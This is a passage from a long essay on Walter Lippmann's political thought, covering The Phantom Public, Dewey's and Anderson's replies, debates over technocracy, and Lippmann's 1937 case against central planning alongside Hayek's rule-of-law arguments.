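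Lippmann also explained why people still hand power to the centre: the causes of their problems are often beyond their reach. Nebraska could not stay dry while liquor came in from other states, so Nebraskans who wanted prohibition had to want it everywhere. People who feared large companies supported large bureaucracies to control them, and ended up unable to control either. Lippmann preferred to check the power of business separately in each factory, office and market, for example by having workers bargain with their employer. That might work for wages, but it would not keep liquor out of Nebraska, and he admitted that he had no new institutions to propose.

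### What is left for the public

Outsiders still have some power, because they can vote, boycott or take sides. Lippmann wanted them to use it only in a crisis, and only to support whoever is following a workable rule or proposing one. A rule here can be a law, a contract or a custom. Outsiders should not try to decide what it says, because they don't know enough. He offered some rough tests that they could apply without understanding the matter in dispute:

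- Assent: do many of the people who live under the rule protest against it, through leaders who can speak for them?
- Conformity: do people break it often?
- Inquiry: which side is less willing to submit its whole case to an investigation and accept the result?
- Procedure: does a proposed new rule say how to interpret it, how to amend it by consent and how much notice people must get?

Suppose 400 farmers supply milk to a dairy company that pays them by fat content, which it measures itself. Half the farmers have broken their contracts and started selling elsewhere. A townsman who knows nothing about milk can see that the arrangement isn't working. The farmers offer to let a university laboratory test the milk, and the company refuses, so for now he supports the farmers. They then propose a contract that names the laboratory and lets either side ask for changes each January with sixty days'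 notice. He can support that too without knowing what a gallon of milk should cost.

The laboratory's experts matter to the townsman mainly because one side refuses to face them. This gives experts less chance to slip their own values into the verdict than they had in the steel dispute Lippmann imagined in 1922. But the townsman may back the wrong side. Lippmann conceded that sincerity is no sign of intelligence, that the test of inquiry is no help if both sides accept it, and that experts are not "always expert". He thought outsiders should stay out of disputes where no test applied. On most questions, they could only support the party in power when things went well and the opposition when things went badly.

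Lippmann's tests have a worse defect: frightened people don't protest. He noted that the South disfranchised its Black population by force. Someone judging that arrangement by the number of open protests and breaches might have concluded that it was working. He granted that public opinion leaves even absolute power alone until that power provokes a crisis, and that somebody else has to challenge it first. But he also wrote that, as far as the public is concerned, any rule is right if everyone affected agrees to it, and outsiders using his tests can't tell agreement from fear.

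### The man on the spot, without prices

Hayek's "man on the spot" and Lippmann's insider are much alike. Both know the particulars of an affair because they work in it, and both lose when a stranger with general knowledge takes over. The two writers also treat people who don't know the particulars in similar ways. Lippmann recommended his theory because it "economizes the attention of men", and Hayek later admired prices for their "economy of knowledge". The townsman who sees farmers breaking their contracts is a little like the pewter maker who sees the price of tin rise. Each learns that something has changed and roughly how to respond, without learning why. But a price can move a little every day, while people usually protest only after much harm has been done.

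In 1925, Lippmann did not explain how insiders' separate choices come to fit together, such as why farmers don't all plant corn and leave no wheat for bread. He said only that "a most intricate mechanism of exchange, of contract, of custom and of implied promises" balances people's dealings with one another.

Lippmann came very near to recognizing the role of prices in a chapter on the nature of problems. He borrowed from the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel the idea that an economic problem is a gap between what people want and the means of supplying it. The gap closes if supply rises or demand falls, and Lippmann thought people should choose between them according to which was possible and which was easier. He did not ask how anyone finds out which is easier. Cassel's textbook goes on to explain that people find this out through prices.

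When Lippmann did discuss a price, he treated it as a matter of dispute. He asked whether a bushel of wheat ought to buy more manufactured goods in 1925 than in 1913, and concluded that no moral principle could settle it. He was right, but farmers can also learn from the ratio how badly other people want wheat.

The book presents markets mostly as a threat. A neighbour of Lippmann's in the country had borrowed money to grow potatoes, but he couldn't sell them for cash, and his bills at the village store were due in cash immediately. New York merchants he had never seen had refused his crop, which struck him like a drought or a plague of locusts. Hayek would have seen the refusal as a signal that people had more potatoes than they wanted. But the farmer received that signal after the harvest, when his only option was bankruptcy.

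In some markets, farmers do get the message earlier. Suppose that in May, before planting, a farmer can already sell autumn wheat at $1.20 a bushel and autumn corn at $0.80 (all figures here are invented). If an acre yields 20 bushels of wheat or 35 of corn at the same cost, wheat will bring in $24 and corn $28, so he plants corn. Lippmann cited a calculation that dealers had sold the grain received at Chicago in 1915 sixty-two times over for future delivery, and took it as a measure of how far removed people's work had become from its results. Hayek could have cited the same figure as a sign of how many people were contributing what they knew to the price. The figure alone isn't evidence for either view, because the sales might have spread news or only guesses.

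### The shoe that pinches

The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in lectures in January 1926, which he then expanded into *The public and its problems* (Dewey, 1927). In a footnote, he acknowledged a debt to both *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*. He accepted that the omnicompetent citizen was an illusion and that the public had lost its way, but he did not want experts to govern. He argued that once experts become a specialised class, they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The person who wears a shoe knows best "that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey valued elections largely because the arguments that come before them bring such troubles into the open.

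Dewey's argument that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches is a good one, but it mostly doesn't apply to Lippmann's position in 1925. Lippmann didn't want experts to govern either, and he would have called the wearer an insider. The argument applies better to his 1922 proposal that a committee of experts settle what a steelworker's family needed. Dewey himself wanted experts to discover and publish facts without framing policy, which is close to the job Lippmann had designed for his bureaus.

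The real disagreement between Lippmann and Dewey was over what outsiders can learn to do. Dewey thought nobody could tell how well ordinary people would judge public questions until they had better information than secrecy and propaganda allowed. In his view, they would not need to investigate anything themselves, only to see how the results affected them. He pointed out that people constantly use knowledge they could never have produced, as when a mechanic talks easily about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not have done. The railway accounts are awkward for this view, since the facts were public and people ignored them. Dewey hoped that conversation in revived local communities would make such facts meaningful to people, but he expressly set aside the question of how likely that revival was.

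Dewey's stronger objection comes from his definition of a public as the people whom a transaction affects indirectly, and seriously enough that they have a common interest in controlling it. For example, smoke from the tin smelter might damage crops downwind while the smelter and the cannery that buys its tin are satisfied with each other. Lippmann thought the public knows of a problem "only when somebody objects", but the farmers may blame the weather for their poor crops and not object. Dewey wrote that people feel many such consequences without perceiving where they come from. Somebody has to measure the smoke before the farmers know to object, so Lippmann's outsiders need experts more than he admitted in 1925.

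In a market, a customer whose shoes pinch doesn't have to explain where. She can buy her next pair from someone else, and a shoemaker who keeps losing customers has to improve or close. Dewey gave markets some credit of this kind, agreeing with Adam Smith that farmers, grocers and butchers supply our breakfast better for profit than they would out of public spirit. But the shoemaker learns less from a lost sale than from a complaint. A customer without money can't even give him that information, and people can't switch to a competing flood wall or police force. The economist Albert Hirschman later called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Hayek's argument is about exit and Dewey's is about voice, and the strengths of each roughly match the weaknesses of the other.

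Dewey also gave an example of producers who responded to prices and were harmed by it. During the First World War, demand for food drove up farm prices, and American farmers borrowed money to grow more. When the war ended, impoverished countries could not pay for as much food, prices fell, and the farmers still owed their mortgages. Like the pewter maker, they needed to know whether the change in price would last, and they could not learn that from the price itself. The example doesn't favour central direction, however, because politicians had also been urging farmers to grow more.

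### Democracy as a way of pooling knowledge

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took Dewey's side in 2006. Her paper *The Epistemology of Democracy* treats democracy as an institution for pooling information that many people hold, which is also how Hayek described the market. It compares three explanations of how democracy might do this.

The first is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which bears on Lippmann's remark that "the compounding of individual ignorances" cannot steer public affairs. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will then be right about 98 per cent of the time, so combining the votes of people who each know a little can give a reliable answer. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per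 cent of the time. Voters who all read the same newspaper are also not independent, and if it misleads them, most will be wrong together.

According to a more recent theorem, a varied group of problem-solvers does better, under certain conditions, than a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. Anderson preferred a third model, taken from Dewey, because it explains three features of democracy at once: people know different things, they talk before they vote, and they learn afterwards from elections and protests whether a policy has worked.

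One of her examples came from the economist Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women collected most of the firewood and fodder, so they knew a great deal about the forest that men did not, but they had little say in the rules, and the groups made worse decisions as a result. Prices would not have revealed what the women knew, because they gathered the wood for their own households and sold little of it. Waiting for a protest would not have been enough for Lippmann's outsiders either, since the women had few chances to make one.

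Hayek's market still has an advantage in speed and detail. A shopper can change her brand of flour tomorrow, while a voter waits years and then has to cast one vote that covers hundreds of issues. Anderson replies that democracy also includes newspapers, meetings and protests, which convey the details that a vote leaves out. Lippmann doubted that many people had time for meetings, and a village deciding about its own forest doesn't refute him, since its members are all insiders.

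### Was Lippmann a technocrat?

Scholars still disagree about this, partly because they rely on different passages. Clavé (2015), in *Comparative study of Lippmann's and Hayek's liberalisms (or neo-liberalisms)*, argues that Lippmann linked information and knowledge to expertise and relied more on politicians to bring about harmony, while Hayek relied on individuals and on order that nobody designs. The best support for this contrast in the 1925 book is the paragraph on fact-finding agencies. Although Lippmann had lowered his hopes for experts, he still wrote there that responsible understanding depends on such agencies, and his footnote referred readers back to the intelligence bureaus.

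Colin-Jaeger calls the doctrine of 1925 "radically anti-technocratic". He argues that the leaders Lippmann wanted people to follow in 1922 were mostly statesmen and other important people, but that by 1925 they could be the head of a local union or of a campaign against pollution in the town's river. Lippmann's statement that no decision by officials or newspaper readers can usually be as good as a settlement between the parties themselves supports this reading. But Colin-Jaeger goes too far when he says that everyone is competent in his own situation. The neighbour with the potatoes was an insider, yet Lippmann described his foresight as "not dependable".

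In *"Il faut s'adapter"* (2019), the French philosopher Barbara Stiegler presents Lippmann as believing that human beings had fallen behind the industrial world they had made, and that leaders and experts would have to help them adapt to it. Lippmann did write that problems arise when things change at different speeds, and cited figures showing that between 1800 and 1918 the world's population grew two and a half times and its commerce forty-two times. This supports Stiegler's point about people falling behind better than her point about experts helping them adapt. In his example of too many cars for a city's streets, Lippmann placed the fault in the relation between the cars and the city, so wider streets or more policemen could also help. He did not say that the people had to be the ones to change.

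In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), the American political theorist Jeffrey Friedman used "technocracy" broadly, for any government that tries to solve social problems and so needs to know what will work, whether experts or ordinary voters are in charge. On that definition, whether Lippmann trusted experts matters less than whether anyone knows what will work. Lippmann's sentence "Modern society is not visible to anybody" best supports this reading, and it applies to the expert bureaus he proposed as much as to voters.

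The historian Tom Arnold-Forster, whose biography *Walter Lippmann* appeared in 2025, also disputes the picture of Lippmann as a technocrat. He had earlier written about Lippmann's quarrel in 1922 with the psychologist Lewis Terman, a champion of intelligence tests. That year, Lippmann both proposed his bureaus and attacked the testers for claiming that they could measure inborn ability. Lippmann was still mocking such experts in 1925, when he observed that writers on how to breed talented people were generally more certain the lower their scientific reputation.

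In both books Lippmann opposed giving experts the power to decide, and in 1925 he also took away most of the indirect influence that his bureaus would have had. But he still wanted political scientists to work out the tests by which the public judges a dispute, and schools to teach those tests. His critics could fairly have pressed him on this, because whoever designs the tests will settle, long before any particular dispute begins, which kinds of protest outsiders learn to notice.

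## Lippmann's case against planning in 1937, and the general rules both men preferred

In two books published in 1913 and 1914, Lippmann assumed that a democratic nation could gradually build a planned and intelligently directed society. When he began work on *The Good Society* (Lippmann, 1937) in 1933, he still thought that a well-trained ruling class might manage it one day. By the time he finished the book, he was convinced that nobody could plan a society for peace and plenty, and he called the idea "as complete a delusion as perpetual motion". Colin-Jaeger notes that in this book Lippmann also first defended competitive markets as a way of coordinating what people do.

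Lippmann published nearly all of his attack on planning in the *Atlantic Monthly* before the book came out in September 1937. He was writing against communism and fascism, but also against Americans who wanted a milder kind of planning. The historian Ben Jackson, quoted in Penn Press' *Paul's Pick for February*, describes the argument as a response to parts of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of recovery and reform.

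### One breakfast

Lippmann observed that a man can sit in his study drawing up plans for society only because other people have produced his breakfast. The coffee came from Brazil, the oranges from Florida, the sugar from Cuba, the wheat from the Dakotas and the milk from New York. Ships, trains and lorries brought it all together, and somebody cooked it with coal from Pennsylvania. If people had to plan all these processes deliberately, he wrote, a single breakfast "would be beyond the understanding of any mind".

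Lippmann thought that everything relevant to a plan would have to pass through a few people at the top. A planner could object that a ministry has thousands of minds, and that a grocer can stock coffee without understanding how Brazilians grow it. But Lippmann pictured the ruler at the narrow end of a funnel whose other end is as wide as the world, able to take in only summaries and theories and to intervene only here and there. Better communications help less than people expect because they also enlarge the job. Roosevelt had the telephone and the radio but governed a continent, and Lippmann doubted that he knew more about his people's wishes than Pericles had learned in Athens by word of mouth.

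The effects of any intervention also spread. Suppose a man and a woman, each married with two children, leave their families, marry each other and have two more children. They have changed ten lives, and can judge the consequences for only two of them. Lippmann thought that tracing such mutual effects through a society would take a kind of mathematics that a few specialists had barely begun to develop. He considered this a bigger problem than a shortage of statistics, because nobody would know how to analyse the statistics or which others to collect.

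Hayek worried more about how the facts would reach the centre at all. Lippmann allowed that the missing mathematics might exist one day, so faster computers weaken his argument more than Hayek's.

### Why war is easier to plan

Many Americans thought that the First World War had shown what planning could do. George Soule, a journalist who favoured planning, wrote that it was "nonsense" to call the same methods physically impossible in peacetime. Lippmann answered that planners in wartime have a list of what to make. The general staff decides how large an army it wants, then works out how many uniforms, shells, barracks and meals that army needs. If it wants a million soldiers and each wears out three pairs of boots a year (invented figures), the planners need three million pairs a year. They can then work out how much leather and thread and how many workers that requires.

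Wartime officials don't have to ask what kind of boots soldiers like. The government rations what is left for civilians and drafts workers into the jobs it needs to fill. People put up with this because they fear the enemy, and they treat anyone who objects as a slacker or a traitor. Lippmann admitted that war economies were "notoriously inefficient". He claimed only that officials can calculate a plan when the whole country has one purpose and somebody has turned that purpose into quantities.

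The Second World War showed that even this can be hard. In 1942 economists at the American War Production Board, among them Simon Kuznets, calculated that the armed forces had ordered more than industry could make, and the services reluctantly cut their programmes. Officials had also given top priority to so many orders for scarce metal that the rating did little to show which should be filled first. Although winning the war was a single aim, officials could not work out from it whether the next ton of steel should go into a tank or a landing craft.

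Lippmann also made the bolder claim that every known planned economy was military in origin or purpose. Russia was his main evidence. Lenin had written in 1917 that running the economy would take little more than record-keeping, which anyone who could read, write and do simple arithmetic could manage. He nationalised the banks that December, hoping to control industry through them without breaking up its organisation. By the summer of 1918 this had failed, and he turned to central direction while fighting a civil war and foreign armies. In Lippmann's view, the later Five-Year Plans were also preparations for war, because a government that mainly wanted to raise living standards would not have built steelworks before clothing factories, or exported food to buy machines while its people went hungry.

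This fits Lange's later description of the Soviet economy as a war economy, but it does not prove that planning must be military, because the examples available in 1937 were too few and too close to one enormous war. Lenin's wartime system ended in 1921, and the first Five-Year Plan began in 1928, when Russia was at peace. Its leaders feared invasion, but they also wanted an industrial country.

### Cars, houses and carpet slippers

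In peacetime no general staff tells the planners what to make. The American writer Lewis Mumford suggested that biologists, moralists and people of cultivated taste could define a normal standard of consumption. Lippmann replied that the government could either hand out the approved goods or guarantee everyone an income. Handing out the goods meant making people like what the experts thought they should. With a guaranteed income, people might buy things that Mumford disapproved of, leaving the planners with too much of some goods and too little of others.

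Soldiers and the very poor need mostly the same few things. As people get richer, they spend more of their money on things they could do without, and their choices vary more. Lippmann reported that Americans spent about $90 billion in 1929, about $20 billion of it on food. That left some thirty million families with $70 billion for everything else, or about $2,300 each.

To show what planners would have to forecast, Lippmann imagined that they decide to make ten million cars over five years, expecting people to buy that many at $500 each. They can work out how much steel, rubber and glass this takes. Then they add a million houses at $3,000. Houses also use steel and glass, and some families will now buy a house instead of a car, so the planners have to redo the figures for cars. Someone then persuades them that homes matter more than joyriding, so they raise the price of a car to $600 and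 cut that of a house to $2,400. They now need less rubber and more cement, fewer filling stations and more bathroom fittings. People who stay at home more may also want more radios and carpet slippers, and fewer roadside cafés.

The changes also affect goods unrelated to cars and houses. At the first prices, people would spend $8 billion on cars and houses together. If they bought 8 million cars and 1.5 million houses at the new prices (invented quantities), they would spend $8.4 billion. That would leave them $400 million less for everything else, so the plans for shoes and furniture would be wrong as well.

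Lange had answered part of this the year before by proposing a planning board that could correct its prices by trial and error instead of forecasting every purchase. But a car factory lasts for years, so somebody still has to guess how many cars people will want before building it. Private carmakers have to guess too, but their guesses differ.

Lippmann thought planners would have no objective way to decide what to produce, even with perfect forecasts. Each set of prices leads to a different mixture of cars, houses, pork and films, and no objective test shows which mixture gives people the most abundant life. He was right, but markets don't pass such a test either, since they give more weight to people with more money. His argument shows that planners must at some point choose for other people, and that they cannot present the choice as a technical finding.

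Lippmann also claimed that planners must override people's choice of work as well as their purchases. He wrote that no adjustment of wages would attract exactly the right number of workers to each job, so the government would have to conscript them. His claim was too strong, because Lange's scheme left people free to choose their jobs and used wages to fill them. Planners may still be tempted to use compulsion when wages fill jobs slowly. In 1947 Britain's Labour government took the power to direct workers into essential jobs in peacetime. It used this power on very few people and gave it up in 1950.

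### Why planners could not answer to voters

Lippmann's political argument starts from the fact that a plan takes time to carry out. Voters who have approved ten million cars and a million suburban houses cannot change their minds a year later, scrap the machinery and ask for blocks of flats and underground railways. The plan could not be carried out if they were free to amend it whenever they liked. So the planners must be able to carry on against the wishes of the people, and must control what people buy and where they work. The result then depends on the planners being benevolent. Lippmann remarked that reformers who wanted to plan everything had no plan for finding such planners, and the people have no way to choose them or to dismiss bad ones.

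Democracies do carry out long projects. A parliament can pay for a dam that takes ten years to build, and the next parliament can cancel it and accept the loss. Cancelling becomes harder as more of the economy depends on the same plan, because a change to the dam upsets the plans for cement, power and every factory that was to use the power. Lippmann's argument is therefore a good one against full central planning, but much weaker against a government that runs a few industries. The British government that gave itself power over workers in 1947 also nationalised the coal mines and the railways, and it still left office peacefully after losing the 1951 election.

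Lippmann had a separate argument about partial measures such as tariffs and subsidies, which he called "gradual collectivism". When one industry gets a tariff, farmers ask for a subsidy and another trade asks for protection from newcomers, because each privilege raises costs for everyone else. People come to expect government to make them rich, while the measures restrict production. Lippmann thought that eventually only a dictator could control the competing groups. Tariffs and subsidies often spread this way, but many democracies have had them for generations without producing a dictator.

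The Chicago economist Frank Knight agreed that collectivism means dictatorship, but in *Lippmann's The Good Society* (Knight 1938) he complained of "the absence of any real argument" for this claim in Lippmann's book. That was a little unfair, given the argument about voters and cars. Knight's own reasoning was more about the kind of people who would end up in charge. He thought the authorities would have to suppress disputes and spread propaganda whether they wanted to or not, and that people who disliked power were about as likely to get such posts as a tender-hearted person was to become "whipping-master on a slave plantation". Hayek later quoted this comparison in *The Road to Serfdom*, in a chapter on why the worst people get to the top.

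Knight accepted that none of this was proof. He thought there was hardly any science that could predict how a government would behave, and that the question depended on judgement about how people use power.

### What each man took from the other

The economic part of the book owes much to the Austrians. In his acknowledgements, Lippmann thanked Mises and Hayek for "a new understanding of the whole problem of collectivism". In a footnote, he credited Mises with apparently being the first to see that a planned economy could not calculate in peacetime. He also told readers they could not discuss the subject without knowing this literature, including Hayek's 1935 collection. He thanked John Maynard Keynes too, Hayek's great opponent in economics, for showing that a free people could regulate a modern economy without a dictator.

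Lippmann now answered the question he had left open in 1925, how people's separate choices come to fit together. If everyone followed only his own taste, he wrote, they might all become locomotive engineers and then discover that nobody had wanted to build locomotives. Prices steer people into trades that fit with other people's, though only "roughly", because most markets are imperfect. He cited Hayek's inaugural lecture in London, "The Trend of Economic Thinking", for the observation that no economist had invented this way of regulating production.

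Lippmann also wrote that abolishing the market would only move it into "the brains of his planning board". Officials would have to find out what everyone can do, how well and how willingly, and what everyone needs and prefers. Hayek made a similar argument eight years later in "The Use of Knowledge in Society", but he had already described an impossible inventory of machines, methods and tastes in the 1935 collection, so Lippmann probably got much of the idea from there.

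Lippmann was harsher about prices than Hayek usually was. He called the market "a ruthless sovereign" because a young man chooses a trade for decades based on prices that may change within a year. People cannot learn new work and leave their homes as fast as prices change. Lippmann thought this explained why so many people, rich and poor, wanted protection from the market.

Lippmann published his political case against planning before Hayek did, in articles from 1936 and 1937 arguing that planning destroys freedom. Hayek took up the same theme in a 1938 essay, "Freedom and the Economic System", and in *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944. In that book he quoted Lippmann's warning that, as central direction increases, people's various aims have to give way to uniformity. Jackson, in *Freedom, the Common Good and the Rule of Law* (2012), calls Lippmann's writings on planning a neglected influence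 on Hayek. He finds early versions of three of Hayek's arguments in them: planning would destroy civil and political freedom, liberty depends on a certain kind of legal order, and opponents of planning should offer reforms of their own.

Lippmann published first, but he may not have been Hayek's only source. Herbert Spencer had predicted in the nineteenth century that socialism would end in slavery, and Lippmann discussed the prediction. Hayek and Lippmann had also both read the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who made the phrase "the rule of law" famous. Colin-Jaeger reports Jackson's further suggestion that Lippmann prompted Hayek's move from economics to philosophy, but objects that Hayek had his own reasons for the move. He still considers Hayek's debt to Lippmann unquestionable. The quotation in *The Road to Serfdom* shows that Hayek knew and valued Lippmann's case, but we can't tell from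 it what Hayek would have written without reading that case.

### Rules of the road

Lippmann used traffic to explain his alternative to planning. Officials can make rules that help all drivers reach their destinations safely, and can improve the rules as they learn. Or they can tell each driver where to go, when to start and which road to take. Lippmann objected to the second method because nobody could agree on where everyone ought to go. He expected officials to favour a few friends, and everyone else to try to replace those officials with others who would favour them instead. He also expected defenders of this method to argue that it would stop joyriders from delaying important errands, save petrol and reduce the time drivers wasted on low amusements.

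The example also shows how limited knowledge leads to general rules. Suppose 10,000 people drive through a town each morning. To direct them, an official would have to know 10,000 errands, how urgent each one is, and when anyone's plans change. He needs to know none of this to write a rule that everyone keeps right and gives way at junctions. Each driver knows her own errand and, because of the rule, what the others will probably do, so she can choose her own route without hitting them. After a crash, a judge only needs to find out who was on the wrong side of the road.

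Hayek used nearly the same comparison in his chapter on planning and the rule of law in *The Road to Serfdom*, contrasting the Highway Code, Britain's rules for road users, with ordering people where to go. In a passage that Colin-Jaeger quotes, he defined the rule of law as government bound by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan their own affairs accordingly. A government that has to decide how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run cannot get the answer from such rules. It has to weigh particular people's interests at the time, and nobody can predict the result.

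Hayek saw another advantage in the lawmaker's ignorance. A lawmaker who doesn't know who will be driving through the junction next year cannot write the rule to favour them. In *The Constitution of Liberty* Hayek compared general laws to laws of nature. Someone who knows that fire burns arranges her kitchen accordingly, and someone who knows the law of contract can arrange her business the same way, without anybody's permission.

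Neither man thought government should leave existing laws alone. Lippmann argued that laissez-faire was a confused idea, because property and contracts exist only through laws that the state enforces. He imagined inventing a mousetrap and having a lifelong right to charge for its use. If the legislature cuts that right to five years, his neighbours can soon make the trap freely, and he may never become a millionaire. The government has then changed the whole mousetrap business without appointing an official to run it. Hayek wrote to Lippmann in the same spirit on 11 August 1937, a few weeks before the book came out. In the letter, which Colin-Jaeger quotes, he said that treating the existing legal framework as unalterable had been "the fatal error of classical liberalism". He had made a similar complaint in 1935, so he did not learn this from Lippmann.

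Lippmann also wanted ordinary people to do much of the enforcing. A government could make it easy for a sober person to sue a drunkard who injures him, instead of sending inspectors to watch everyone who drinks. It would be welcome if the two settled the matter over lunch, though an inspector who accepted lunch would look corrupt. Once a court has awarded damages in one case, other people can predict the consequences and will usually behave accordingly without being watched. Lippmann made an exception for crimes such as murder, which the state must prosecute itself.

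Lippmann preferred judges to planners for a reason that continues his 1925 argument, in which he asked the public only to watch whether people followed workable rules. Judging between two claims, he wrote, takes "a wholly different kind of knowledge" from running the claimants' businesses. A judge who could not manage a dairy can still decide whether it cheated a farmer. The judge needs a sense of what counts as evidence, and Lippmann thought a state could reasonably expect its officials to have one.

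Traffic rules don't determine where to put the roads. Somebody has to decide that, and to decide it well he must estimate where people will want to go. He can't get the answer from a general rule, and he can't always get it from prices. Lippmann wanted the state to do a great deal of this kind of work.

### The Paris colloquium

*The Good Society* briefly made Lippmann the best-known figure among liberals who opposed planning. Hayek told the French philosopher Louis Rougier about the book before it appeared, as Colin-Jaeger recounts, and Rougier proposed a French translation in July 1937 on the strength of the magazine articles. In August 1938 Rougier brought twenty-six people together in Paris for the Walter Lippmann Colloquium, including Lippmann, Hayek, Mises, Michael Polanyi and the German economists Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow. Walter Eucken, another German economist, could not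 leave Germany. The participants rejected central planning but disagreed about what had gone wrong with liberalism. Mises mostly blamed governments for interfering with markets, while Rüstow thought that markets left to themselves had also damaged society. Some of them used the word "neoliberalism" for the renewed doctrine they wanted. Rougier set up a centre in 1939 to continue the work, but the war soon ended it.

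### Lippmann's programme and Hayek's

Lippmann would have used general laws to change a great deal. He thought the state should educate people well enough to change trades, protect soil and forests, and manage the value of money. His list also included eugenics, which many reformers still supported then. He wanted new investment to go where workers lived, so that they wouldn't have to leave their towns to find jobs. He would have made sellers liable for false claims about their goods. He also wanted the state to insure workers against losing their livelihood to a new machine, and to pay for this from the extra wealth the machine produced.

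Lippmann did not want the law to be neutral between strong and weak bargainers. A labourer who does not work today can never sell that day's work, so he has to accept a bad offer sooner than his employer does. Lippmann proposed that the law give organisations of workers, farmers and consumers collective rights and corresponding duties, just as it lets investors form companies. He saw that these organisations would be tempted to become monopolies, and wanted the law to forbid that.

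Lippmann wanted to take some privileges away from companies, including the freedom to keep profits and reinvest them as their managers chose. They would have to raise new money from investors instead, which would subject their plans to a market test. He objected to large groups of companies under one owner for reasons Mises would have recognised. When a steel group's own mines supply its mills at a price set by head office, its managers cannot tell whether the mines are subsidising the mills or the other way round.

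Taxes would pay for the public part of this programme. Ideally, Lippmann would have taxed only unearned income, such as the profits of monopoly, but he did not think officials knew how to separate it from earned income. In the meantime he accepted heavy inheritance taxes and an income tax that rose steeply with income. He wanted to spend the money on health, schools, public works and insurance rather than cash payments, which he thought relieved poverty without removing its causes. Following Keynes, he also argued that the rich in a wealthy country may save more than private business can use, so the state should tax or borrow the surplus and invest it.

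Hayek agreed with some of this. In *The Road to Serfdom* he accepted limits on working hours, a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and state help with social insurance. In a 1960 essay on corporations, he too proposed giving each shareholder a claim to his share of the profits. But in *The Constitution of Liberty* he attacked progressive taxation and wanted to curb trade unions' power to coerce workers and employers.

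Lippmann and Hayek both claimed to follow general rules, but they disagreed over taxes. Suppose a law takes half of any income above $100,000. This law was general enough for Lippmann because the government announces it in advance and it names nobody. Hayek objected that a majority earning less than $100,000 could use such a law to impose a burden on the minority that the majority would never bear. He preferred everyone to pay the same percentage. Requiring laws to be general doesn't settle which tax to choose without a decision about how general they must be.

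Public investment raises a different problem for Lippmann. He pointed out that a good school or fertile soil in fifty years' time has no market price, and concluded that the state must provide for them because private investors won't. Officials therefore cannot use prices to choose which school to build or which river to dam. Lippmann admitted he could not say how much a country should invest this way. His own argument about the narrow end of the funnel also applies to the officials who would decide.

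After 1941 Lippmann drifted away from the group that had met in Paris. He wrote mostly about the war and foreign policy, and he did not go to Switzerland in 1947 when Hayek founded the Mont Pelerin Society to bring liberal thinkers together again. In *The Public Philosophy* (1955) he argued that Western democracies had grown weak because mass opinion had too much power over governments, especially in questions of war and peace. He wanted people to recover a shared belief in a natural law that binds both rulers and voters. Although he had mocked those who claimed to speak for the purposes of society as a whole in 1925, he now thought that a public interest existed and reasonable people could recognise it if they thought clearly and set their own advantage aside.

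Hayek remained suspicious of anyone who claimed to know the common good. Lippmann's change was less sudden than it may look, because he had already written about a "higher law" that forbids arbitrary treatment of anyone in the last part of *The Good Society*. But that law only limited what rulers could do, while his later public philosophy required citizens to agree on much more.

### Who can tell a good rule from a bad one

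Knight thought Lippmann's reforms were mostly sensible but his confidence in them was naive. He was astonished to read repeatedly that there was "no reason whatever" why the state should not do this or that. Each reform would have drawbacks, and some would interfere with others. A government would have to try them gradually and in a sensible order, which itself takes planning. Knight also rejected Mises's claim, which Lippmann had accepted, that a socialist economy could not calculate. In theory, he wrote, a socialist government might run things much as they were run in the United States. He did not explain how it would get the prices it needed to do so, and on that point Mises and Hayek had the better argument.

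Knight's criticism was stronger on legislatures. Lippmann wanted lawmakers to behave like judges who choose the fairest settlement between rival interests. Knight observed that a legislature sometimes has to choose a direction for the whole country, because people disagree about values as well as interests. No judge could have found a fair settlement between slaveholders and people who thought slavery was wrong, the way a judge might divide a disputed field between two farmers, and Americans settled that question by civil war. General rules let people with different aims live together only if they already agree on who counts as a person with rights.

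A general law can also fall mainly on some people. A ban on Sunday trading applies to every shopkeeper, but a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturday loses a second day's business. Hayek answered in *The Constitution of Liberty* that a law may treat a group differently if people both inside and outside the group accept the distinction. This test is useful for laws that openly single out a group, but it works less well for the Sunday law, which doesn't mention any group.

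Another difficulty is that the rule of law protects people's plans only from the government. A 2026 issue of the journal Cosmos + Taxis on *The Constitution of Liberty* at sixty-five includes Brian Kogelmann's essay "Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law", and the three things in its title are hard to reconcile. Suppose a weaver spends five years learning her trade under laws that never change, and then somebody invents a better loom that makes her skill worthless. Her plan fails even though she could predict exactly what the government would do.

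Hayek could reply that no law can protect the weaver from the loom without stopping the inventor from carrying out his plan, and that she remains free to look for other work. That is true, but it means predictability cannot be the only argument for general rules in a changing economy. Lippmann's insurance against new machines is a partial remedy that leaves the inventor free, follows a rule announced in advance, and pays the weaver while she learns another trade.

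The hardest question for both men is how anyone can choose good rules if nobody sees society as a whole. Lippmann's mousetrap illustrates the problem. Suppose one inventor must spend $50,000 to perfect a trap that will earn him $10,000 a year, and another must spend $150,000 on a different trap that will earn the same. Ignoring interest, the first needs five years of protection to recover his money and the second needs fifteen. A five-year patent would keep the second trap from being developed, while a fifteen-year patent would make buyers of the first trap pay its inventor for ten years longer than necessary, or $100,000 in all. To choose well, the legislature would need to know how many inventors of each kind there are, including those who gave up because the patent was too short, and it lacks this knowledge for the same reasons a planning board would.

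The legislature's task is still easier than the planning board's. It needs to know roughly how inventors in general respond to patents, but not which trap anyone should invent next. If it chooses badly, inventors can adapt, as drivers adapt to an awkward junction. Judges also see many particular disputes and can adjust the law gradually as they learn what goes wrong. Lippmann admired the English common law partly because it had grown this way. Hayek added that useful rules tend to last because the societies that follow them do better than others, even if nobody there can explain why.

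But a rule may also last because it suits powerful people, as the laws of slavery did for centuries. And mistakes in a law are harder to notice than mistakes in business. A company that makes bad mousetraps loses money within a year or two, but a legislature gets no similar warning when a bad patent law prevents inventions. Lawmakers would do better if they had records of what inventors spent, how quickly rivals copied them, and what happened in countries with shorter patents. Something like the intelligence bureaus that Lippmann had proposed in 1922 could collect those records.

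## Designing a central body that depends on local knowledge

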